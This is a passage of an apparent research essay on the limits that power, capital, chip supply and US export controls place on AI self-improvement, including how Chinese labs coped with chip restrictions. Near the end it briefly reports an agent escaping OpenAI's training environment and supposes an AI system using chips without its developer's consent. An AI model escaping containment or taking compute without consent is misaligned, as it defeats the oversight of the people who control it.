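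If the projection is right, compute cannot keep growing at its present pace until 2030. AI computing capacity has been growing 2.6-fold a year, and leading chips get about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so their electricity use has to grow about 1.9-fold a year. Suppose AI used only 100 of the 485 terawatt-hours that data centres consumed in 2025, which is probably too low. The agency's projection would allow AI about 490 by 2030, and the present trend would pass that in 2028. Electricity use could exceed the projection if governments changed their policies or developers built more of their own power stations. But Cunningham and colleagues also expect that power, capital and the growth of the wider economy may constrain future growth in compute.

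Waiting for a grid connection often takes longer than building the data centre. In 2024 Dominion Energy, the main utility in Northern Virginia, said that large new sites might have to wait up to seven years. SpaceX's laboratory, then called xAI, opened Colossus 1 about four months after starting work in a disused factory, partly by running gas turbines on the site. Other developers have done the same, and now they have to wait for turbines. Three companies make most of the large ones and have orders for years ahead: GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan. Turbines are the closest thing to a choke point in electricity, but developers can also use smaller engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries.

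A government or grid operator can refuse to connect new data centres across a whole region. Ireland's grid operator effectively stopped accepting them around Dublin in 2022, and companies built elsewhere. Control can also continue after a data centre is built. A 2025 Texas law requires large new data centres to let the grid operator cut their power in an emergency. The law is meant to prevent blackouts, and an operator could not lawfully use it to slow down an AI laboratory. But it shows that a grid connection can be built to let the operator cut power to chips already installed.

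Such a switch is more powerful when chips are concentrated in a few enormous sites. Anthropic's Indiana campus, which had about two fifths of the company's compute at the end of 2025, gets its electricity from one local utility, though Anthropic now spreads its work over more sites. No regulator has asked that utility to consider what the chips are used for.

### Cancelled data centres

Neighbours have more power over where data centres are built than over how many are built. They object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills, and their opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in early 2026. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks this opposition, counted $98 billion of American projects blocked or delayed by opponents from late March to June 2025. Delayed projects made up most of that sum.

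In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected Project Blue, a large data centre whose original plan required the city to annex its site and supply it with recycled water. The developer kept the site, which was outside the city limits, and switched to air cooling, so it no longer needed the annexation or water that the council controlled. That December the state's regulator approved the project's electricity contract.

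Each refusal like this can still delay a developer by months, and if enough places refuse, the remaining sites with spare power become scarce and expensive. That would slow every laboratory that depends on new data centres, including those with the best safety records, but would not affect existing fleets. Nobody coordinates the refusals, and councils refuse sites for reasons that have little to do with self-improvement. By contrast, TSMC, the government of Taiwan and the government of the United States could each reduce the supply of accelerators to the whole industry with a single decision.

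## Who provides the money, and whether AI can enlarge its own supply

Someone has to pay for accelerators, buildings and electricity long before a model trained with them earns anything. Much of the money comes from four cloud and internet companies: Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculates from their results that they spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year.

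This investment now uses up most of the cash their businesses produce. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, was $62 billion over the past twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend about $1 trillion in 2027. That would be about $270 billion more than in 2026, an increase more than four times their latest free cash flow, so they would need much higher profits or a lot of borrowing. They also can't cut back quickly. Google's parent company, Alphabet, for example, had committed to $924 billion of future purchases at the end of September.

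Data centre capacity limited Microsoft more than money did. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that the company lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because other firms were late in delivering data centre capacity, and that its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply.

### How the laboratories pay their bills

OpenAI depends heavily on investors. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that its operating loss also rose, to $10.9 billion from $10.1 billion the quarter before. This means OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. It is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and the $11 billion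 it has raised so far in this round would cover one more quarter of such losses. Revenue growth may also have paused. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) reports that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before.

Anthropic is in a stronger position. It earned about $17 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating profit. It went public in November and raised about $117.6 billion before fees from the offering and a private sale alongside it (Anthropic, 2026). The offering price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

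Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), which examines the document Anthropic filed before the sale, finds that the company already had $131 billion. The new money brings that to nearly $250 billion. Anthropic now spends roughly $10 billion a quarter on compute, so this would last six years at the current rate even if customers paid nothing. If compute spending doubled every year, it would last about two. But Anthropic has also committed to buying about $800 billion of compute, over three times its cash, so it needs its revenue to keep growing or investors to keep investing.

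Chip makers also invest in their own customers. The buyers in the $26 billion private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC. Some of that money will come back to them as orders for chips. In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages that depend partly on how many AMD chips OpenAI installs. Such deals let a laboratory order more than its revenue would cover, but if the laboratory fails, the supplier loses both its investment and its sales.

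Lenders are paying for a growing share of data centres. Meta will put up only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent the sites once they open. Data centre companies have also borrowed against their chips. CoreWeave raised $2.3 billion in 2023 with Nvidia accelerators as security.

Governments invest too. The state funds of Qatar (QIA) and Singapore (GIC) invested in Anthropic's September 2025 funding round. In August 2025, the United States government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel.

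### Votes, contracts and vetoes

Few of these funders could order a laboratory to slow down. Under the share structure described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), members of the public get one vote per share, while strategic partners, such as the chip makers, mostly hold shares with no votes. A company run by the seven founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, chooses most of the board. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

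OpenAI's investors have limited control as well. Under the October 2025 restructuring, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors, although Microsoft received a slightly larger stake. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new compute, which had let it keep that business from other cloud companies. In return, OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders hold most of the votes, so other shareholders could not force either company to invest less.

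| Funder | Formal power | What a refusal would do |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | Own the chips and rent them under contract | Could cut off compute, within the contract's limits |
| Chip makers | Supply contracts, usually no votes | Would slow the arrival of new chips |
| Private investors | Sometimes board seats or a veto over sales of the company | Would stop new money, but not take back the old |
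| Lenders | Loan terms and a claim on buildings or chips | Would make expansion dearer; after a default, they could seize assets |
| Public shareholders | Votes, usually too few to win | Would lower the share price |
| States | Law, besides any shares they own | Could forbid the activity altogether |
| Customers | Can leave when their contracts allow | Would reduce revenue within months |

Most investors can therefore only decline to invest again. Those who bought Anthropic's shares were also warned what they were paying for. Mowshowitz reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it.

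Customers can act faster than investors, but they respond to quality and price. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from over 140% to about 47% in the third quarter, while OpenAI cut prices and released competitive models. The money moved from one laboratory to another, which does little to slow the industry.

### The autumn fall in AI shares

In autumn 2026, many investors sold shares at the same time. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% on October 29, their worst day ever, although Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled. Slow growth in Google's search advertising was a large part of the reason. Amazon's shares dropped about 7% that evening after heavy AI spending had pushed its free cash flow to minus $42.4 billion over a year. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). An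 index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026).

A lower share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money, though it doesn't reduce the cash the company already has. A company that loses a quarter of its value has to sell a third more shares to raise the same sum. This matters more to OpenAI than to Microsoft, which can pay for most of its investment out of its own earnings.

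The November sell-off seems to have had little effect on the leading laboratories so far. Anthropic priced its shares above the expected range two weeks later. In October, before the worst of the fall, the four large companies all said they would spend about as much in 2026 as planned. Their plans for 2027 will be a better test of the effect.

### From capability to revenue to more chips

A laboratory with better models can earn more money, spend it on more chips and data, and use them to build still better models. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration in software leaves out this loop because it assumes a fixed supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues add the loop, using a framework from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026).

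Suppose capability rises by 1%. That rise leads to further gains by three routes:

- **Research:** more capable AI finds better algorithms, which make AI more capable.
- **Training and data:** more capable AI earns more money, which buys training compute and data.
- **Research compute:** the money buys chips for experiments and for running AI researchers, which leads to better algorithms.

Progress keeps accelerating if the gains from all three routes add up to more than 1%. In symbols, the condition is

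c × r / (1 − d) + y × (t + q) + c × y × (e + k) / (1 − d) > 1.

As before, d is the direct effect of past ideas on new ones, c is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability, and r is the effect of capability on the rate of new improvements. The new letter y is the percentage by which money rises when capability rises by 1%. A 1% increase in training compute raises capability by t%, and a 1% increase in data raises it by q%. The effects of experimental compute and inference compute on the rate of algorithmic improvement are e and k. The formula applies when d is below 1 and additions to every input grow in proportion to the money available.

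If y is zero, only the research route remains, and the condition is the same as for software alone. If y is large, progress can accelerate even when software alone would slow down, because the loop supplies the chips that would otherwise become the bottleneck. The training-and-data route doesn't need better algorithms.

In September, Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the research route at about 0.6, so money would have to supply the other 0.4. They have not estimated the strength of the money routes, but a rough calculation is possible. If effective compute measures capability, c and t are both 1. Suppose also that doubling research effort doubles algorithmic efficiency, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, that compute accounts for two thirds of research spending, as Ho and Whitfill guess, and that data adds nothing. The two money routes then add up to 1.67 × y, so y has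 to be at least 0.24 for the total to reach 1.

The laboratories seem to pass this test easily. Their revenue has grown about threefold a year while effective compute has grown about tenfold, which implies a y of 0.48. However, some of that revenue came from customers who were just starting to use abilities that models already had. A laboratory can also buy more chips without raising their price only if it is a small enough buyer. When every laboratory tries to triple its spending, part of the extra money goes to higher prices.

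The economy as a whole fails the test by a wide margin. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8% over the next three years. If effective compute grows 1,000-fold in that time, y is about 0.001, which is about 200 times too small. Executives may well be underestimating AI, but the economy would pass the test only if they were underestimating it by a very large factor.

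Both results can be right for a while, because AI companies can grow by taking a larger share of an economy that hardly grows. They can even grow before their revenue does, because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, most of the laboratories' spending is financed by outside investors, who pay for expected revenue. The loop can therefore speed up just because investors are optimistic, or stall after a quarter of poor financial results, even if the models are still improving.

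### Running out of GDP

AI spending cannot keep taking a larger share of the economy for long. Cunningham and colleagues call this the risk that "we run out of GDP", citing forthcoming work by one of them, the economist Basil Halperin. If the four large companies' capital spending kept growing by 84% a year, it would pass a tenth of today's world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year, in less than five years and all of it in a little over eight. Long before that, AI would have to compete for money with housing, factories and other investments.

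Reaching this limit would slow AI progress but not end it. Growth rates from Genewein and colleagues imply that compute now grows 3.75-fold a year. If spending could grow only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year, cheaper chips would still let compute grow about 1.5-fold a year, which is about a third as many doublings a year as now. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic progress would eventually slow in the same proportion.

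The objection is strong as long as AI adds little to economic output, but it weakens if AI makes the whole economy grow faster, because the limit then rises. AI could do this most directly by making chips cheaper or more plentiful, which would ease the shortages of both chips and money.

### AI that designs better chips

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, describes two hardware feedback loops. In one, the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Existing factories then produce better chips, which developers use to train better AI.

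AI already does small parts of chip design. Since 2020, Google has used AlphaChip to arrange blocks of circuitry on its TPUs. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024) reports that the system does in hours what takes people weeks or months. In an earlier chip, it placed 10 blocks and used 3.2% less wiring than human experts. In the sixth generation of TPUs, it placed 25 blocks and used 6.2% less. Some outside researchers tested the published method and found that older software often did as well or better. Google replied that they had skipped the stage in which the system learns from earlier chips. Nvidia used a similar approach to design adders, the circuits that add two numbers. Its best design took up 25% less space than one from standard design software at the same speed. Nvidia's H100 accelerator contains nearly 13,000 circuits designed by AI.

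These gains are in parts of a chip, so a 6% saving in wiring does not raise computing power by 6%. Chips also improve every year without them. The published examples show that the loop exists, but it is still weak.

Forethought expects AI to take over chip research later than software research. Much of the knowledge passes between specialists inside companies that do not train AI, so data on it are scarce. The tasks are also more varied, and many ideas need a physical experiment. Even so, Forethought estimates a 65% chance that progress in chips would accelerate by itself once AI did all the thinking. In the past, each doubling of research inputs produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, and acceleration requires more than one. But those inputs included equipment and experiments as well as thinking. If thinking accounted for only a fifth of the gains, doubling it would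 produce just one doubling of computing power per dollar, and progress would not accelerate.

Manufacturing also delays every round. Even if AI finished a new design instantly, making and installing the first chips would take months, and introducing a new manufacturing process would take months more. Old chips would still make up much of the stock. Suppose the chips sold in nine months normally double the world's AI compute. If a new design made each of those chips twice as powerful, total compute would triple instead, only 50% more than with the old design.

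### AI and robots that build more chips

In the chip production loop, AI and robots do all the physical work, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories. Forethought considers this the loop most likely to accelerate by itself, and gives an 80% probability that it would. Its reasoning is that if robots can build everything needed to make more robots and chips, twice as many robots can build twice as much. Any improvement in the robots then raises the return above 1, unless scarce materials become harder to extract faster than technology improves.

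It is also the slowest to start, because robots would have to do a huge range of jobs that people do now, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Robots might shorten the construction time, but only once they exist in large numbers.

| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room to grow before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
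| Chip technology | Many months to make new chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10⁵-fold on Earth |

Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% if the software and chip technology loops run together, and 90% if all three loops do. It calls these numbers very rough, and they leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

Chips are far from their physical limits. Forethought thinks they could improve about 100-fold with current kinds of technology, and about a million-fold before they approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. If chips keep improving 1.5-fold a year, the 100-fold gain would take 11 years and the million-fold gain 34. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might allow further gains.

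Energy sets the limit on chip production. If AI uses 100 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, which is probably an underestimate, a 100,000-fold increase in chips of today's efficiency would need over 300 times as much electricity as the world now generates. Forethought assumes that AI could eventually capture a large amount of solar energy on Earth, and that capturing all the sun's energy from space would allow another billion-fold increase. If generating capacity grew only at its usual pace, electricity would run short long before that.

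A laboratory whose AI designed its chips would still depend on TSMC to make them. Forethought expects a self-improvement loop through chip technology to spread power from the laboratories to the countries in the supply chain, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If robots built the factories, countries with strong industry and permissive rules, such as China and the Gulf states, might play a larger part.

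### How long a shortage could last

If investors stopped funding its losses, OpenAI could run short of money within months, and would have to cut its costs by about half once its reserves ran out. Anthropic could keep up its present spending for years but could not expand as it has promised. The chips already in data centres would keep working. If one laboratory failed, the owners of its chips would look for another customer, perhaps at a lower price, and the remaining laboratories could use them for research. A fall in the market is therefore more likely to slow the growth of AI compute for a few years than to reduce it.

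Chip shortages last longer when they begin earlier in the supply chain. Packaging capacity can multiply within two years, but new factories and lithography machines take longer. AI could shorten some of these delays. Better chip designs could start to help within about a year, but robots that build factories probably could not help much before the 2030s. Laboratories may feel short of chips even while supply grows quickly, because more capable AI makes each additional chip more valuable.

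High prices eventually relieve an ordinary chip shortage because they pay for new factories. They help much less when suppliers are not allowed to sell to a buyer, who then has to get chips in secret, rent them abroad or build a separate supply chain.

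## What happened when chips were withheld from Chinese laboratories

Chinese laboratories have done all three since October 2022, when the United States stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to them. This is the closest case to a test of withholding an input from laboratories that want to advance. The test is imperfect because the rules changed often and were widely evaded, and nobody knows how Chinese AI would have developed without the restrictions.

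### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The first controls date to October 7, 2022, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. They covered chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. A later CSIS paper, *Where the Chips Fall*, points out that the second condition was easy to avoid. For China, Nvidia made the H800, an H100 with slower connections, and could sell it legally for several months in 2023. Buyers could also make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

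In October 2023 the US government extended the ban to chips like the H800. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS (2023) saw this as an attempt to cut China off without hurting American companies more than necessary. In December 2024 the government restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory and added 140 organisations to its list of restricted buyers, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.

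US export policy then changed several times in 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January, would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. The administration also stopped sales of the H20, another weakened Nvidia chip, in April and allowed them again in July. In December, the president said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers.

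Throughout this time, Chinese laboratories could rent banned chips in other countries. For nearly twenty years, the US government had held that providing cloud computing is not an export, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to change this, but the bill also needed the Senate's approval.

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 avoids the problem by controlling the chips instead of the service. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits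 in each number it handles. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, that many chips would take just over a year to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American. In early December Congress was weighing stricter chip controls as part of its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026).

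### A tenth of the compute, and seven months behind

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many to train o1. MiniMax and Z.ai are small companies, and Alibaba and ByteDance can afford far more, so a tenfold gap may not hold for China as a whole. Epoch AI guesses, with little confidence, that the overall ratio has not changed much over time.

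The best Chinese models still trailed the best American ones, at least up to the end of 2025. Every frontier model on the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Whether it showed that China had caught up, as some people concluded, depends on the test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) places K3 on the Epoch index between two OpenAI models that were about five months old. On another popular index, which gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding problems, the gap was under two months. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was behind a seven-month-old model. Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026),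 puts China six to eight months behind overall and cites an assessment by the American and British governments of K3's hacking abilities. Parekh's *AI* (2026) summarises a report in The Information that DeepSeek's own researchers discussed the gap in October.

| Estimate | Date | Chinese models behind by |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch index, average | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months |
| Epoch index, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
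| Index weighted towards agents and coding, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Government assessment of hacking abilities, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | about 6 months |
| DeepSeek researchers | October 2026 | 3 to 6 months |

Most of these figures give the age of the American models that Chinese ones now match. The gap is longer when measured by the time Chinese models will take to reach the current frontier. Based on the trend up to July, scaling01 expected them to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 11 months after its April 2026 release. Anthropic's scores had been rising by 25 points a year and Moonshot's by about 14.

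Bloomberg Intelligence measures the gap in performance rather than time. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that its figure averaged 10 to 15% over a year, then fell to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. China Daily, a state newspaper, reports in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the figure was about 3% by October. Percentage gaps can shrink just because all models are nearing the top score on a test, so they are weaker evidence of catching up than a gap in months. All these comparisons leave out models that American laboratories have built but not released.

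A steady ratio of compute should produce a steady lag. If two laboratories' compute grows at the same rate and one always has a tenth as much, the one with less compute follows the same path some months later. The controls seem to have delayed Chinese laboratories without limiting how far they can progress.

### How the laboratories made up part of the difference

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute at the frontier grows roughly tenfold a year, so a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' training compute should be about a year behind. If the real lag is about four and a half months, the middle of the DeepSeek researchers' range, Chinese laboratories have made up about seven and a half months in other ways.

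The best-known way Chinese laboratories have coped with having fewer chips is by training more efficiently. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800s, and developed methods that reduced the memory a model needs while running and the cost of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI accepts that a shortage of compute pushes laboratories to take risks on ideas for using less of it. But it thinks American laboratories probably find new methods at least as fast, because they can run more experiments and pay more for talent, and because some methods save more compute in larger training runs. The modern Transformer-based language model, the scaling laws and the reasoning model all came from Google and OpenAI.

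Copying ideas takes fewer resources than inventing them. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less training compute. However, a laboratory that understands a rival's method on the day it is released still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it. American laboratories can also copy Chinese methods, especially from open models. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying closes much of the gap.

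The evidence is patchy, but Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation, which here means training a model on a stronger model's answers, can make up for having several times less compute, though not ten times less. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers, one with 32 billion parameters scored 62% on a test of graduate-level science, against R1's 72%. One with 1.5 billion scored only 34%, so a very small model cannot learn everything from a stronger one. Distillation needs little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

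The DeepSeek researchers estimated that the gap could widen to nine months if American companies stopped distillation completely. That would mean distillation accounts for about four and a half of the seven and a half months that Chinese laboratories have made up, and efficient training and copying account for the other three. These figures depend on an internal guess and a round number for compute, but they agree with Epoch AI's ranking.

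OpenAI and Anthropic have policed distillation much more aggressively since September 2026. Chinese researchers say the newest American models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts.

### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

Laboratories also tried to get around the shortage. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes an early case in which the Chinese company iFlyTek rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. Others bought chips through intermediaries. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At $30,000 each, that would be about 100,000 chips, which is a lot for a start-up but only about a twelfth of the H100 equivalents that Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

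The United States cracked down on chip smuggling in late 2025, and renting chips abroad became the more popular way to get access to them. The Information reported that the vast majority of Moonshot's Nvidia chips were in data centres outside China and were vital to training Kimi K3. The White House said that Moonshot had used banned chips in Thailand, as well as data taken illicitly from American laboratories.

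China's own chips are improving but scarce. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, although the controls were meant to keep Chinese factories at 14 nanometres or above (smaller is more advanced). But Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's. Nvidia said in November that it was halting all sales to China, and Beijing has been blocking imports of Nvidia's chips and pressing companies to buy Chinese ones.

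The remote-access rule therefore closes the most important remaining source. Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses all its overseas compute, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would advance half as fast and fall another six months behind every year. It has already dropped a planned $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

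Other companies report delays too. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but may now not release it until early 2027 or later. Tencent said its next model would be late, and Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

### Did the controls work?

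McGuire thinks the chip controls have held Chinese laboratories back. In his view, China has kept its position only by exploiting every available route to American technology, and is becoming more reliant on it. Distillation replaces only part of training, so he recommends cutting off the compute that the rest requires. The delays of November 2026 support his view, since they came as the United States closed the last large gap in the controls.

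They are not yet strong evidence, though. Moonshot's longer interval is a forecast by people with an interest in the policy, and data centres had until February to comply. American companies began blocking distillation two months before the rule, so the two effects are hard to separate. One source on Z.ai blamed the missed November release partly on distillation safeguards, and expected the chip rule to cause a further delay.

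The opposite reading is that Chinese laboratories learned to do more with less because chips were scarce. Bloomberg Intelligence describes American laboratories as relying on plentiful chips and Chinese ones as taking a leaner approach. Some figures fit this reading. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with about 120 times as much compute as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, yet Grok 4 scored only two points higher on the Epoch index. When GLM-5.5 was late, Z.ai released a model with a quarter as many parameters, and says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

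But Grok 4 was an unusually inefficient model, and Z.ai's figure is self-reported. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also doesn't fit the view that Chinese laboratories kept up by being efficient. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4, and Moonshot charges more for it than OpenAI and Anthropic charge for some versions of their flagship models. Moonshot trained it on foreign chips and got to within about five months of the frontier.

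Both readings can be partly true, because a laboratory can become more efficient and still progress more slowly than it would have with more chips. Going by the rough figures above, access to American models did more than efficiency to keep the gap small. If the gap stays near five months through 2027 even with distillation and overseas chip rental mostly blocked, that will be good evidence for the efficiency reading. If it grows to a year instead, the controls mattered a great deal and those workarounds had been hiding their effect.

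Controls also give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain, a drawback that the gap in months doesn't measure. If China succeeds, the United States loses this form of control. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is much less sure about the longer run.

### Why an automated laboratory may respond differently

Chinese laboratories were behind the frontier, so they could read about methods that had already worked and train on the answers of better models. This suggests that a shortage of chips would slow a laboratory at the frontier, which has nobody to copy, more than it slowed DeepSeek or Moonshot.

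The Chinese laboratories also had human researchers, who can keep working when chips are scarce. In a fully automated laboratory, the researchers themselves run on chips. Under the production function from earlier, with equal weights and σ at 1, a laboratory that keeps its human staff but has only a tenth of its former chips does research at 0.32 times its former pace. If its researchers are AI systems and it cuts the chips for researchers and experiments equally, both inputs fall to a tenth, and so does its pace, whatever σ is.

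Other differences make withholding chips look less effective. Chinese laboratories' compute kept growing during the controls, though from a low level, and none of them had millions of artificial researchers, so their experience gives almost no evidence about how much that many could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. An American laboratory cut off from new chips would start with a million or more accelerators already installed. AI systems can also help a laboratory use whatever chips it can get. Kimi K3, for example, is among the best models at writing the low-level code that makes accelerators run efficiently.

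Automation could also make the same delay matter more. Epoch AI expects laboratories with more compute to run more artificial researchers, which could widen the gap in capabilities even if the ratio of compute stayed the same. If the leaders progressed twice as fast, a six-month lag would represent as much progress as a one-year lag does now.

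## Whether those who hold the inputs could and would limit self-improvement

The United States withheld chips from another country's laboratories. But to slow self-improvement at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, the holders of chips, data centres and money would have to withhold them from their own customers, the companies they have invested in, or their own researchers. A holder can do this only if it knows how the chips are being used, can refuse to supply them, and has a reason to refuse.

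### What each holder can see and refuse

Nvidia knows who buys its accelerators but not what buyers compute with them, and TSMC knows even less. Reuters reported in October 2024 that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip it had made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei AI processor. Chip makers also have little reason to turn American laboratories away. Data centres bring in 93% of Nvidia's revenue, and if Nvidia refused a laboratory, Google, AMD or Amazon would gain the sale. If all four agreed to refuse, they would probably break antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit supply.

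Cloud companies see more because they meter chip-hours, electricity and network traffic. They would almost certainly notice a run that used 10,000 accelerators together for a month. But small experiments look much like other customers' work, and contracts and encryption usually prevent the cloud company from reading code or data. It can still learn a customer's purpose in other ways. In September 2025, Microsoft stopped providing some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after *The Guardian* reported that the military was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it had found evidence supporting the report in its own business records, without reading the customer's content.

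Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI. If they stopped renting chips to these companies, they would lose the rental income and their stakes would lose value. Google and SpaceX compete with Anthropic, so they have a commercial reason to refuse it chips, but refusing would free those chips for their own work on AI self-improvement.

The laboratories' leaders can see every job on their chips and stop any of them the same day, and in 2026 some paused or postponed training. OpenAI says that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its closed training environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had caused the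 delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety and security work had not progressed far enough. The company also moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to safety and security, and is now moving more than 100 others (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

Investors see the least, and their main power is to refuse new money. They have mostly bought shares because they expect fast progress, but they did not obviously punish the delay. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Share prices move for many reasons, though, and six weeks is a short delay.

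States can ban an activity, but without reporting laws they know little about what happens inside a data centre. A government may also fear losing control of AI and still want its own country's laboratories to win. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and that American legislation has largely stalled. Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may pass a bill, but Trump could veto it. The Netherlands could stop the supply of new chipmaking machines, and Taiwan the supply of new chips, but doing so would damage one of each country's most valuable companies and anger the United States.

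All this assumes that the developer wants to run the research. If an AI system were using the chips without the developer's consent, the cloud company and the state would share the developer's reason to stop it.

### Competitors who ask for limits

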